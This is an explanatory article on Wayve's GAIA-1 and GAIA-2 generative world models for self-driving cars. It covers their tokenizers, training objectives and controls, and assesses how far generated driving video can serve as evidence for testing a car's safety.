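# Alex Kendall and Wayve's GAIA world models for driving

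## Kendall's case for learning a simulator from driving data

GAIA (Generative AI for Autonomy) is a family of neural networks that generate video of driving. Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software, released GAIA-1 in 2023, GAIA-2 in March 2025 and GAIA-3 in December 2025. All three are world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop, given its past and the actions taken in it. For example, given a few seconds of street video and an instruction to brake, such a model produces the video that should follow. Wayve built the GAIA models to help train and test its driving model, the separate neural network that drives the car.

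Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, is a New Zealander who co-founded the company in 2017 while finishing a doctorate in deep learning at Cambridge. By July 2026 Wayve had raised $2.8 billion from backers including Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan, according to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Wayve (2026) describes the London rides it offers through Uber as supervised, and the law requires a human in those cars, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Mercedes-Benz will use Wayve's software for driving assistance, not autonomy, as Popa (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*.

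### Why end-to-end driving is hard to test

When Kendall started, most developers split driving into parts. One component detected the objects around the car, another predicted where they would go, and another planned the car's next move using hand-written rules and a detailed map. Kendall proposed replacing all of this with a single network, according to SoftBank Vision Fund's *Reimagining the road to self-driving cars*, a profile by one of Wayve's investors. In this approach, called end-to-end driving, one trained network turns sensor input into driving output, with no hand-written driving rules in between. Kendall's reason, given in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a November 2025 interview, is that every drive brings something new. No set of training data will contain all of it, so the system has to generalise.

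This makes the car harder to check. If a car built from separate components runs a red light, engineers can look at whether the detector missed the light or the planner mishandled it. A single network has no separate components or written rules to inspect. Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief of Nissan, which plans to sell a van with Wayve's system, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also uses end-to-end learning but keeps coded rules and maps beside it, because it does not think the learned part can guarantee safety alone. Kendall argues in the Sequoia interview that engineers now have good tools for studying these networks, and that nobody should expect to trace a complex machine's decision to one line of code. Even if he is right, developers must still judge the driving model largely by its behaviour, by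 putting it in a great many situations and seeing what it does.

The simulator has to present those situations as camera images, often from several cameras at once. Engineers can test a conventional planner with a list of nearby objects and their positions and speeds, but an end-to-end model takes images as input. The images have to be realistic enough that the model reacts as it would on a road.

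Recorded drives have perfectly realistic images, but those images can't change in response to a new driving model's actions. Suppose a Wayve car followed a cyclist down a narrow street, and engineers replay the footage to a new model that chooses to overtake. The next frame still shows the view from behind the cyclist, because that is where the ego vehicle (the car whose cameras and actions the model represents) was. The engineers learn that the new model would act differently from the original driver, but not whether overtaking would have gone well. To find that out, they need a closed-loop test, in which the driving model's actions change the images it receives next.

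Hand-built simulators allow this and work much like video games. Programmers model the streets, vehicles and weather, and write code for how pedestrians move. The simulator tracks the exact position of every object, and engineers can repeat a test precisely. But every new type of street takes work to build, pedestrians do only what programmers have scripted, and the images don't quite look like camera footage. The difference between how a driving model performs in simulation and on the road is called the sim-to-real gap.

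A world model learns the simulator from recordings instead. Write xₜ for the camera images at moment t and aₜ for the ego vehicle's action, such as its steering and speed. The world model estimates

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next view, given the views and actions so far. In a closed-loop test the driving model takes in the current images and picks an action, the world model generates the next images, and the driving model picks again. The result is a rollout, a generated continuation of a scene in which each part depends on the parts before it.

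Engineers don't have to program how a cyclist behaves in a learned simulator, because the world model learns this from recordings of real cyclists. If few of those recordings include a close pass, the simulated cyclist's reaction to one is a guess, however lifelike it looks. Errors can also build up, since each generated view is the basis for the next. When a rollout ends in a crash, the engineers must work out whether the error was in the driving model or the world model.

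### Prediction at Wayve before GAIA

Wayve's first well-known result used no world model. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a car to follow a lane by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. The network started from random parameters and used images from one camera. Its reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took control. According to SoftBank Vision Fund's profile, the car, a two-seat Renault Twizy, was driving along a country lane at normal speed within 20 minutes. The method was "model-free", meaning that the network learned which actions led to more reward but did not learn to predict the road ahead. It therefore had to make all its mistakes in a real car with a person ready to take the wheel, which is much less tolerable at a London junction than on an empty lane.

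Wayve tried learning a simulator from data the same year. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) had trained networks to imitate computer-game environments from recorded observations. Wayve did the same with driving footage from Cambridge, then trained its driving system inside the learned simulator. Packt Hub reported that the car could also drive in rain, although the footage came only from sunny weather. The simulator was crude; Kendall told Sequoia that its network had 100,000 parameters and simulated an image of 30 by 3 pixels. Five years later, GAIA-1 had 9 billion parameters.

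What happens next on a street is also uncertain. A car waiting at a junction may pull out or stay, and a model that predicts the average of the two predicts something that will not happen. Anthony Hu, Kendall and others at Wayve addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Future Prediction for Video Scene Understanding* (2020). Their network learned to predict a range of likely futures from the video so far, by comparing its predictions with what the recording showed next, and could then sample different futures from that range. It predicted what kind of object each pixel would belong to, how far away it would be and how it would move, but did not generate video. A driving policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) used the same internal representation.

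In *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022), Hu, Corrado and colleagues, again with Kendall, trained a world model and a driving policy together from recordings of expert driving. The model made its predictions in a latent space, a compressed numerical representation of the scene. Its driving score beat the previous best by 31% in a town and weather that were not in the training data. The town was virtual, and the data came from CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator (InfoQ, 2022), so the world model had learned the regularities of another simulator. GAIA-1 was trained on video of real British streets instead.

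Kendall co-wrote the GAIA-1 report but not the GAIA-2 report by Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), and Wayve's announcement of GAIA-2 quotes its chief scientist, Jamie Shotton. Kendall makes his own case for world models in his interviews and a press statement from 2023. He claims that world models provide simulation at scale, produce rare scenarios, and help to validate safety. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

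### Simulation at scale

Kendall made this argument most clearly in 2025, on Episode 6 of *Tech Unheard*, a podcast by the chip designer Arm. He said that engineers can hand-code a simulator to replace real data in a simple environment, but the physical world is too varied for that, so the best simulators for robotics are "end-to-end data driven in themselves". By his account, Wayve was by then assembling more than 100 petabytes of driving and other data. A company with that data already has material to train a simulator on, and each new country or camera layout in the data can widen what the simulator covers without anyone modelling it by hand.

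Kendall told Arm that generated video gives "leverage" on real data but does not replace it, because the generator itself has to learn from real driving. He repeated the point to Sequoia about six months later. His claim is more modest than the word "simulator" may suggest, and it implies that the quality of the generated video depends on the recordings used to train the generator.

For closed-loop testing, Kendall's important claim is that simulated road users respond to the ego vehicle. When Wayve (2023) published the GAIA-1 report, he praised the model's control over a scene, "including the way other agents in the scene react" to the car. He called the videos ideal for research, training and validation. His statement included no measurement of how often the simulated reactions match those of real people.

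By November 2025 he was more guarded about the work's progress. Asked which research breakthroughs were still needed, he put measurement near the top, including a simulator that "closes the real-world gap at scale and can run efficiently", and he said that generative world models need a great deal of computing power. He also endorsed a saying in the field: "If you have a perfect simulator, you've solved self driving and vice versa." His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go by searching through simulated play. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, because AlphaGo's simulator was perfect only because the rules of Go are short and completely known, and nobody has such rules for a street. If the saying is true, a company that has not solved driving does not have a perfect simulator either, so it has to work out how good an imperfect one must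 be for a given job.

Kendall also credits world models with some of the car's driving behaviour. He told Sequoia that Wayve's car edges forward at a turn with a blocked view until it can see, and slows down in fog, because its training included predicting what happens next. This claim is about training the driving model, so it could be true even if GAIA were a poor test environment. He offered it as an observation from a demonstration drive. To test it, Wayve would have to compare the car with one trained on the same data without the prediction task.

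### Scenarios too rare to record

Kendall wants to simulate situations that, he told Arm, are "either too rare or too unsafe to collect in the real world". He expects a world model to generate them by combining elements that appear separately in its training data. His example, in Yee's *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars*, an account of a podcast by the chipmaker Nvidia, is a crowd of pedestrians in snow. A model trained on footage of crowds and footage of snow, he argues, can generate a snowy crowd that no Wayve car has filmed. He similarly described a corner case in the Sequoia interview as a couple of unusual things happening together.

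Recombination works best when the combined elements do not affect each other. Snow changes how a street looks, which a generator can probably learn from empty streets. Snow also changes how people walk, where they cross and how long a car takes to stop. A model that had seen crowds only in dry weather could generate a snowy street where people walk as they would on dry ground.

Wayve put numbers on rarity when it announced GAIA-2. The release, which Automotive World's *Wayve unveils GAIA-2* reproduces, puts the US crash rate at about one per 535,000 miles driven and the share of crashes that involve a tree at 0.064%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the distance between tree collisions:

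535,000 ÷ 0.00064 ≈ 836 million miles.

A fleet that recorded 10 million miles of average driving would have about a 1.2% chance of capturing a tree collision. For a 95% chance, it would need roughly 2.5 billion miles. The tree collision rate used here may be too low. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, so this rate would mean fewer than 4,000 tree collisions annually, which looks more like a count of fatal ones. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, a fleet would need tens of millions of miles for each example.

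So recorded driving will contain very few such crashes, and Kendall is right that waiting for them is unworkable. The calculation doesn't show that generated crashes are accurate, and if anything it raises a doubt, because the world model learns from the same kind of driving. A collision that hardly ever appears in the recordings is out-of-distribution for the generator, meaning unlike anything in its training data, and there is little real footage to check the result against. The doubt is weaker for the moments before a crash, because skids, swerves and late braking are far more common than collisions. A driving model mostly needs practice at those moments, while it can still avoid the tree.

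### Help in validating safety

Kendall words his safety claim more cautiously than the other two. He predicted on the Nvidia podcast that generated scenarios will "play a huge role in both learning and validating" the performance that safe deployment requires, without claiming that simulation would be enough. He told Arm that proving levels of safety is among the harder problems in AI. He told Sequoia that a developer cannot simply add data and hope that "hallucinations go away", and has to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

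Wayve has made bolder claims in its publicity. In the GAIA-2 release, Shotton spoke of "infinitely more tests than we can do in the real world", and the company wrote that such tests ensure its driving models "are prepared for both common and safety-critical situations". The number of tests cannot establish that by itself, because if the world model makes pedestrians a little too predictable, every rollout will repeat the error.

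Kendall mentions learning and validating together, but validating tolerates less error. If Wayve trains a driving model on a slightly inaccurate generated clip, later tests on real roads can still expose any harm. If Wayve uses the clip to test the model, the same flaw can let the model pass when it would have crashed in reality, or make it fail when it would have coped. Before using generated scenes as safety evidence, Wayve has to show that a driving model's successes and failures in them match those on the road, especially in dangerous situations, where road data is scarcest. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025 for the stated purpose of evaluation.

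## GAIA-1, 2023: predicting driving video token by token

Wayve unveiled GAIA-1 in June 2023 with 1 billion parameters and had enlarged it to 9 billion by October, according to The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles*. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger version, which handles video much as a language model handles text. A language model learns to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. In GAIA-1, a token can also represent a small patch of a camera image or the car's speed.

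GAIA-1 consists of three networks. A tokenizer with 0.3 billion parameters compresses each camera frame into tokens. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has 6.5 billion parameters and predicts the tokens of later frames. A video decoder with 2.6 billion parameters turns those tokens into pictures. The transformer is the world model itself because it predicts what happens on the street, while the decoder mostly determines how that looks.

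### From camera frames to tokens

The camera records driving video at 25 frames a second, and GAIA-1's transformer uses every fourth frame, or 6.25 a second. Each frame is 288 pixels high and 512 wide. The tokenizer produces one token for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 18 rows of 32, or 576 tokens per frame.

For each patch, the tokenizer computes a vector (a list of numbers) and replaces it with the nearest entry in a table of 8,192 vectors, which it also learned in training. The token is that entry's position in the table. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, each token takes 13 bits, and a frame shrinks by a factor of roughly 470, from about 3.5 million bits to 7,488.

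Compression this severe loses a lot of information, and the training objective determines what is lost. A tokenizer trained only to reproduce pixels could use much of its capacity on the texture of brick and tarmac. Hu and colleagues therefore also trained its features to match those of DINO, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures, whose features carry information about what kind of thing is in view. After this training, patches showing the same kind of thing, such as vehicles, road or sky, have similar vectors. The transformer can then predict that a patch will contain part of a bus without predicting each reflection in its paint. Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with colour-coded images but do not measure how much it improved the predictions.

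Text and actions go into the same sequence as the image tokens. A ready-made language model, T5-large, turns a description of the scene into 32 tokens for each time step. The ego vehicle's action consists of its speed and the curvature of its path, with one token for each. Each time step therefore has 32 text tokens, 576 image tokens and 2 action tokens, or 610 in total. The 26 time steps in about four seconds of video have 15,860 tokens.

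### Predicting the next token

The transformer learns by minimising this loss:

L = − Σₜ Σᵢ log p(zₜ,ᵢ | all z before it, c up to t, a before t)

Here zₜ,ᵢ is image token number i in frame t, c is the text and a is the action. For each image token in a recording, the transformer assigns a probability to each of the 8,192 possible tokens, using the earlier frames, the earlier tokens of the same frame, the text so far and the actions before that frame. The loss is small if the token that came next had a high probability. A probability of one half adds 0.7 to the loss, and a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9.

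The training loss is computed only on image tokens. Text and actions are conditioning inputs, which the video should match. Hu and colleagues supplied actions in 40% of training examples, text in another 40% and neither in the rest, so GAIA-1 can also continue a scene without instructions. In that case it also predicts the ego vehicle's movement.

The transformer generates video one image token at a time, drawing each from its predicted probabilities. If it always takes the most likely token, the video gets stuck repeating itself. Drawing from all 8,192 possible tokens also fails, because the probabilities of very unlikely tokens are unreliable and a bad token becomes input for everything after it. If these unlikely tokens together had 1% of the probability at each draw, a frame of 576 tokens would contain about six of them. Hu and colleagues settled on drawing from the 50 most likely tokens,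 which gave a mix of predictable and less predictable tokens similar to that in real frames.

Guidance strengthens the effect of a text prompt. The team's text came from narration and stored metadata, which did not always describe the video well, so a prompt alone may have too little influence. With guidance, the transformer computes its scores for the next token twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

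final score = (1 + s) × score with prompt − s × score without prompt

Suppose s is 2 and the prompt specifies rain. A token typical of wet tarmac scores 5 with the prompt and 4 without it, so its final score is 7. A token that scores 4 both times stays at 4. The prompt alone makes the wet token about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and guidance makes it about 20 times as likely. Guidance also reduces variety between videos. Its effect accumulates from frame to frame, so the team weakened it as a video went on.

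Top-50 sampling and guidance both improve the video, but they change the probabilities that the transformer learned from real driving. Engineers therefore can't use how often an event appears in GAIA-1's output to estimate how often it happens on the road.

Videos longer than four seconds need a sliding window, in which the oldest frames drop out of the input as new ones arrive. Hu and colleagues generated stable videos lasting minutes this way. But frames that have dropped out no longer directly constrain the next frame, so if the car drove round the block, the street could look different when it returned.

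### From tokens to video

The decoder is a diffusion model. The team trained it by adding noise to real video and teaching it to predict that noise, with the image tokens as a guide. To generate a clip, the decoder starts from pure noise and removes it over 50 steps, producing images that fit the tokens. It works on seven frames together, because decoding each frame separately gave inconsistent video. Each later batch reuses two finished frames. The decoder then fills in the frames between existing ones, doubling the rate to 12.5 frames a second and again to 25.

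*Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) describes the usual way to build such systems, which is to train an encoder and decoder together and then train a generative model on the encoder's output. GAIA-1 departs from this by discarding the tokenizer's original decoder, which worked on single images, and decoding with the video diffusion model instead.

Hu and colleagues got steadier objects by decoding each clip backwards from its end. This suits clips whose actions are known in advance, but in a closed-loop test the later actions are not yet known, so the decoder would have to work forwards and lose that gain. The GAIA-1 report proposes closed-loop use but includes no closed-loop test.

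GAIA-1's main stated limitation is that it generated video slower than real time. One second of video takes 3,600 token predictions, one after another, before the decoder starts. Hu and colleagues point out that GAIA-1 can generate many videos in parallel, which helps with a large batch of tests but doesn't make any single one faster. A simulated drive can be paused until each image is ready, so slow generation mainly makes testing more expensive. Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, described a second limitation in The Engineer's *Wayve announces first generative AI model for autonomous driving* (2023), which is that GAIA-1 predicted the view from only one camera.

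### Training data and the scaling test

Wayve trained GAIA-1 on 4,700 hours of its own driving video, about 420 million images, recorded in London between 2019 and 2023. To stop common conditions from dominating, the team sampled rarer places, weather, steering and speeds more often than they occurred in the recordings. This only partly corrected the imbalance, so a type of weather 100 times rarer than another in the recordings would be about 10 times rarer in training. The transformer took 15 days to train on 64 Nvidia A100 chips.

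The team held back another 400 hours for validation. Some of these drives were in areas excluded from the training data, and others followed the team's usual routes. Comparing results on the two groups shows whether the model has memorised particular streets. The excluded areas were in the same city, so the split doesn't test how GAIA-1 would perform in other cities.

Hu and colleagues used the unfamiliar roads for a scaling test. They trained versions of the transformer that were 10 to 10,000 times smaller than the final one, with between 0.65 million and 650 million parameters. Each used less than a twentieth of the final model's computing power. The team fitted a curve to the smaller models' losses that falls quickly at first and then flattens towards a floor, and it accurately predicted the full model's loss. Language models follow similar curves. The team concluded that more data and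 computing power would improve the model substantially.

This is the best quantitative evidence in the report. It shows that larger versions of the model assign more probability to what actually came next on roads they were not trained on, and that Wayve could forecast this gain before training them. But the loss is an average over all image tokens, and a distant pedestrian stepping off the kerb may occupy only two of the 576 in a frame. A model could therefore lower its loss by predicting buildings better without getting better at predicting the pedestrian. Each prediction is also scored with the real preceding tokens as input, so the loss doesn't measure the errors that build up in a rollout.

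A similar but smaller model shows both problems. In *VaViM and VaVAM*, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) trained an open video model for the car-parts maker Valeo, also using 576 tokens per frame and next-token prediction. Their scaling curve predicted the loss of their largest version, with 1.2 billion parameters, to within 0.06%. That version's pictures were also closer to real footage than those of the smaller versions, by a standard measure in which lower is better. But on one dataset its score worsened from 16.8 to 26.1 over four generated frames, covering two seconds. The score for real frames passed through the same tokenizer rose only from 9.8 to 10.4.

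Bartoccioni and colleagues then built a driving model on the video model's internal features and tested it in closed loop. Larger models and more data did not consistently make it safer. The models were much smaller than GAIA-1, and the result is more relevant to whether a network learns to drive by predicting video than to whether generated video makes a good test. Still, it is a reason not to infer safer driving from a falling loss.

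### Steering into oncoming traffic

The evidence for most of GAIA-1's abilities is example videos. From one recorded clip, the model generated one future in which a white vehicle reversed to let the ego vehicle through and another in which the ego vehicle slowed to give way. It also generated scenes with sun, rain, fog or snow in response to text prompts. These examples show that GAIA-1 can generate different plausible futures, but they don't show whether it generates each one about as often as it would happen on a real street.

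The report's strongest claim is that GAIA-1 can extrapolate to driving that was not in its training data. Hu and colleagues had GAIA-1 continue one clip under four steering commands (left, hard left, right and hard right) at constant speed, and judged the geometry of the generated views accurate. In another example they forced the car to the right, which in Britain is towards oncoming traffic, and the generated oncoming car manoeuvred to avoid a collision. They argue that GAIA-1 must have extrapolated because the expert drivers in the training data would never have steered like this.

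If GAIA-1 can do this reliably, it matters a great deal for testing, because a flawed driving model will get into positions that a good driver avoids, and a simulator is useful there only if it still predicts correctly. But the recordings probably contained similar situations. On narrow London streets, careful drivers often cross the centre line to pass parked cars, and oncoming drivers make room for them.

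The avoided collision could also reflect how few crashes recorded driving contains. From such data, a model could learn simply that oncoming cars do not hit the ego vehicle, and it would then generate an escape whether or not a real driver had time to react. One video can't distinguish this from a correct prediction of how drivers respond. Hu and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made or how often the other car failed to react, and they compare none of the reactions with real ones. They could have taken close encounters from the 400 held-out hours, generated many continuations of each with the ego vehicle's recorded actions, and checked whether other drivers braked or swerved about as often as in reality.

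### LeCun's praise and his objection to generating pixels

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an investor in Wayve, praised GAIA-1 in Wayve's press release of 3 October 2023. He said that he had long advocated "world models and planning" and that GAIA-1 was "an impressive demonstration of how well this works" in driving. His praise goes further than the evidence, because the technical report lists planning among the possible uses of world models but includes no experiment in which GAIA-1 plans.

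It also fits awkwardly with an argument LeCun made before and after it. In a September 2022 ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said he had given up on learning about the world by predicting video frames. His example was a self-driving car, which needs to predict other cars, cyclists and a child running after a ball. He said the leaves on roadside trees and the ripples on a pond are unpredictable and irrelevant, so a model should not use resources on them. He also objected on mathematical grounds that a model can easily give a probability to every word in a dictionary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. In the same interview he called companies such as Wayve "a little too optimistic" about what large networks could learn from data alone.

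LeCun's best-known criticism of this approach came in February 2024, four months after he praised GAIA-1, when OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world. He wrote on X that generating pixels to model the world for action was "wasteful and doomed to failure", as Landymore reported in *OpenAI's Video-Generating AI Is "Doomed to Failure," Says Meta's Top AI Scientist*. He was no less critical in 2026, when he told an audience that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

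GAIA-1 largely avoids the mathematical objection because its transformer predicts a frame's 576 tokens one at a time, each from a vocabulary of 8,192, instead of assigning a probability to the whole frame in one step. Multiplying the 576 probabilities gives the probability of the frame's tokens. LeCun allows for this kind of case in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), where a slide reads "Generative prediction only works for text and other discrete modalities", and GAIA-1's tokenizer makes video discrete. This defence does not apply to Wayve's next model, GAIA-2, because Russell and colleagues built it on latent diffusion instead of next-token prediction.

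The complaint about waste applies less strongly to GAIA-1, because its transformer does not predict pixels and its tokenizer was trained to match DINO's features, which favours the kind of object over its fine texture. But the tokenizer also had to preserve enough to reconstruct the image, so a tree still takes up tokens, and the loss gives a patch showing leaves the same weight as a patch showing a cyclist. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of the scene and can omit the leaves altogether.

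However, testing an end-to-end driving model requires camera images, which a JEPA does not produce by itself. Landymore notes that LeCun sees "nothing wrong" with generating pixels if the aim is to make videos. His objection therefore applies more to Kendall's suggestion that predicting video teaches a car to drive than to using GAIA-1 to render tests. Invented leaves do little harm in a test, but an invented reaction from an oncoming driver can change the result. A model that predicted only abstract representations could get that reaction wrong too.

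## GAIA-2, 2025: several cameras and control over other road users

GAIA-1 could support only a narrow range of tests. It generated the view from one camera, but a driving model that uses several cameras needs matching images for all of them. A cyclist coming up on the inside at a London junction, for example, may be visible only to a side or rear camera. GAIA-1 also gave engineers no direct way to position other road users. They could set the ego vehicle's speed and curvature and describe the scene in text, but to get a cyclist in the right place, they had to keep generating until one appeared there.

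GAIA-2 generates up to five matching camera views, and engineers can specify where other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians should be. Russell and colleagues also replaced GAIA-1's discrete tokens with continuous ones and its token-by-token prediction with a form of diffusion. This diffusion takes place in latent space and determines what happens on the street, whereas GAIA-1 used diffusion only to turn finished predictions into pictures.

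### Compressing five camera views

GAIA-2's tokenizer takes 24 frames from one camera, each 448 pixels high and 960 wide. It produces a grid with 3 time steps, 14 rows and 30 columns. Each cell of the grid is a token made of 64 numbers, which describes a patch of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames. Counting three colour values per pixel, the compression is

(24 × 448 × 960 × 3) ÷ (3 × 14 × 30 × 64) = 384.

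Most latent diffusion models shrink each side of the image by a factor of about 8. GAIA-2 shrinks each side by a factor of 32, because a transformer runs faster on fewer tokens, and compensates by storing more numbers in each token. GAIA-1 needed 3,600 image tokens for a second of video. At 25 frames a second, GAIA-2 needs about 1,300 per camera, for images with almost three times as many pixels. But a distant pedestrian can fit inside a single patch, so one token may have to represent her position, her movement over eight frames and the wall behind her.

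The encoder compresses each group of eight frames separately. The decoder restores several groups together, which keeps the video smooth from one group to the next. As with GAIA-1, the team trained the tokenizer partly to match DINO's features.

The world model is a transformer with 8.4 billion parameters. It works on 48 frames, or about two seconds, from all five cameras:

6 time steps × 5 cameras × 14 rows × 30 columns = 12,600 tokens.

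Each of the transformer's 22 blocks combines information first across all five camera views at the same moment, then across time. The first step lets the model keep a van's size and colour the same when the van moves from the front camera's view into a side camera's.

### Flow matching

Russell and colleagues trained the transformer by flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion training used for GAIA-1's decoder. Write x for the latent tokens of the real future frames and ε for random noise of the same size. For each training example, the team picked a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixed the two:

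m = τx + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real video. The transformer has to predict the velocity, which is the change that leads from the noise to the data:

v = x − ε

Its loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

L = E‖v − f(m, past frames, actions, other conditions, τ)‖²

Here f is the transformer's output and E is the average over training examples. Suppose one of the numbers in a token is 3 in the real video and the noise is −1. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, and the correct velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving from 0 at velocity 4 until τ = 1 gives 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3, the real value.

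The transformer receives only the mixture, which many combinations of video and noise could have produced, so a squared-error loss trains it to predict the average velocity over all of them. Flow matching still avoids the problem of the car at the junction, where the average of waiting and pulling out is a future that never happens, because it generates the video gradually. GAIA-2 starts from pure noise and takes 50 steps, calculating a new velocity at each one. Early on, the mixture is compatible with both futures and the velocity points somewhere between them. As the noise clears, the mixture comes to resemble one future more than the other, and the later velocities point towards it. Different starting noise can lead to a different future.

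The team drew τ from two distributions. About 80% of the examples came from one centred on light to moderate noise, and the other 20% came from one close to pure noise, with a typical τ of about 0.05. At that level no fine detail survives, so the transformer has to learn the layout of the scene and the paths of moving objects.

GAIA-2 refines all the new tokens in a window together instead of making thousands of predictions in sequence, as GAIA-1 does. But each of the 50 refinement steps runs the whole transformer on up to 12,600 tokens, and Russell and colleagues acknowledge that generating video in or near real time still takes a lot of computation. As with GAIA-1, this mainly makes testing more expensive.

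### What engineers can control

The ego vehicle's action again consists of speed and curvature. Because the vehicle's movement changes every part of every image, the team fed the action into each transformer block through a dedicated route, which made the video follow the action more accurately.

Engineers control other road users with 3D bounding boxes, each of which gives a road user's category, location, size and orientation. Wayve retrained an existing 3D object detector on its own data and used it to label the training video instead of labelling by hand, so GAIA-2 also learned from the detector's mistakes. The team randomly hid some of the box information during training, so engineers can leave out a detail such as a car's orientation and GAIA-2 will generate a plausible one. The boxes don't show which road user is which from one moment to the next, so the transformer has to infer whether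 two successive boxes belong to the same one. This is easy for a car alone on the road and probably harder in a dense group of cyclists.

Engineers can use labels to specify the country, weather, time of day, speed limit, lanes, crossings, traffic lights and type of junction. They can also enter the position, focal length and lens distortion of each camera. Wayve can therefore generate the same kind of scene for a sports car and a large van, which matters because it sells software to several carmakers.

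Two further controls use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise content. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, gives similar embeddings to an image and a text that describes it. Russell and colleagues trained GAIA-2 with CLIP embeddings of video frames, so engineers can substitute the embedding of a phrase to request, say, a mountain road that no label covers. The second control uses embeddings from Wayve's own driving model, each of which summarises a recorded situation, such as overtaking. GAIA-2 can generate many variants of the situation from one such embedding. This is convenient for producing training data but has a weakness for testing, because if the driving model overlooked a pedestrian in the original recording, its embedding may not include her. The variants would then leave out the pedestrian, whom the driving model needs to practise on.

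These controls can be combined, but the number of training examples that include all of them falls quickly as more are added. The team hid each condition in 80% of training examples so that GAIA-2 would learn to work without it. Any given set of five conditions was therefore present in fewer than one example in 3,000.

### Four ways to generate a clip

Generation from scratch, which made up 70% of the training, starts with noise in every frame and uses only the controls. In one example, Russell and colleagues supplied only the speed profile of a car setting off from rest, and GAIA-2 generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. For a car slowing to a stop, it generated a London taxi in front of the car.

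These scenes are plausible because GAIA-2 has learned which surroundings usually go with which actions. In a test, this could hide a driving model's faults. If a faulty model sets off at a red light, GAIA-2 may become more likely to generate a green light, because cars in its training data rarely set off on red. The fault would then look like good driving. Real frames that show the red light should weaken this effect, but engineers would have to check that they remove it.

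To continue an existing video, GAIA-2 takes three time steps, or 24 frames, as context, generates what follows, adds this to the context and repeats. A closed-loop test needs this mode, which made up only 20% of the training. One time step covers eight frames, so the simplest arrangement would let the driving model change its action about three times a second. The GAIA-2 report includes no closed-loop test. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA-2 occasionally generates inconsistent objects or movements, particularly in long or complex scenes, and a closed-loop test of a busy junction is likely to be both long and complex.

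The remaining 10% of the training is inpainting, in which the model regenerates one region of a video and leaves the rest unchanged. To add a new vehicle to footage of a real street, engineers mask part of the footage and place a box there.

GAIA-2 can edit real videos without extra training. Engineers add enough noise to a video's tokens to erase its surface appearance but not its layout, and the model then removes the noise using different labels. The team turned one drive into versions in sunshine, rain and snow, at sunset and at night. Because the ego vehicle follows the same path in each, engineers can examine how weather alone affects a driving model's decisions. The snowy version is more questionable as training data, because it pairs a snow-covered road with the speed and braking of someone driving on a dry one. A driving model that imitated it would learn to go too fast.

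### Forcing a turn into oncoming traffic

Russell and colleagues describe two ways of generating a safety-critical scenario. In the first, the ego vehicle causes the danger. One of their examples repeats GAIA-1's forced turn towards oncoming traffic with the newer model, and GAIA-2 would produce it as follows:

1. The encoder compresses real frames of an ordinary drive, with a car approaching in the opposite lane.
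2. The engineers set the curvature to the right and leave the speed unspecified.
3. GAIA-2 fills the future time steps with noise and removes it in 50 steps, keeping the real frames fixed and following the curvature.
4. It adds the result to the context and continues.
5. The decoder turns the tokens into video.

In the resulting video, the ego vehicle slows down as it veers across the road, and the oncoming car swerves to avoid it. Nobody specified either response. As with GAIA-1, the avoided collision may reflect a lack of crashes in the training data. Wayve trained GAIA-2 on about 25 million two-second sequences, recorded between 2019 and 2024 in the UK, the US and Germany. If the sequences don't overlap, they total roughly 13,900 hours, about three times as much as for GAIA-1. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 280,000 miles. At the US crash rate in Wayve's release, an ordinary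 sample of this size would contain about half a crash. The true number could be higher, because Wayve balanced the data to include more unusual conditions and city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, but it is probably still tiny.

A group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured the effect of such data on two other driving world models, Vista and GEM, in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). For 100 dashcam videos in which the ego vehicle crashed, the group gave each model the view from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a crash in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. Most often, the generated ego vehicle left its prescribed path, for instance by braking, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In other scenes, the second road user changed course or vanished.

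The group did not test GAIA-2, which may do better. But in GAIA-2's example, the ego vehicle slows and the opponent swerves, two of the same ways of avoiding a collision. The slowing did not violate any instruction, since the engineers had not specified a speed. The engineers could make the test harder by fixing the speed, shortening the distance until no real driver could react in time, and counting how often GAIA-2 generated the collision.

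More varied training data seems to help. The Wisconsin group trained its own model on 6,194 real crash clips as well as routine driving, and gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. This model generated a crash in 86 of the 100 scenes, but in only 8% of uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection.

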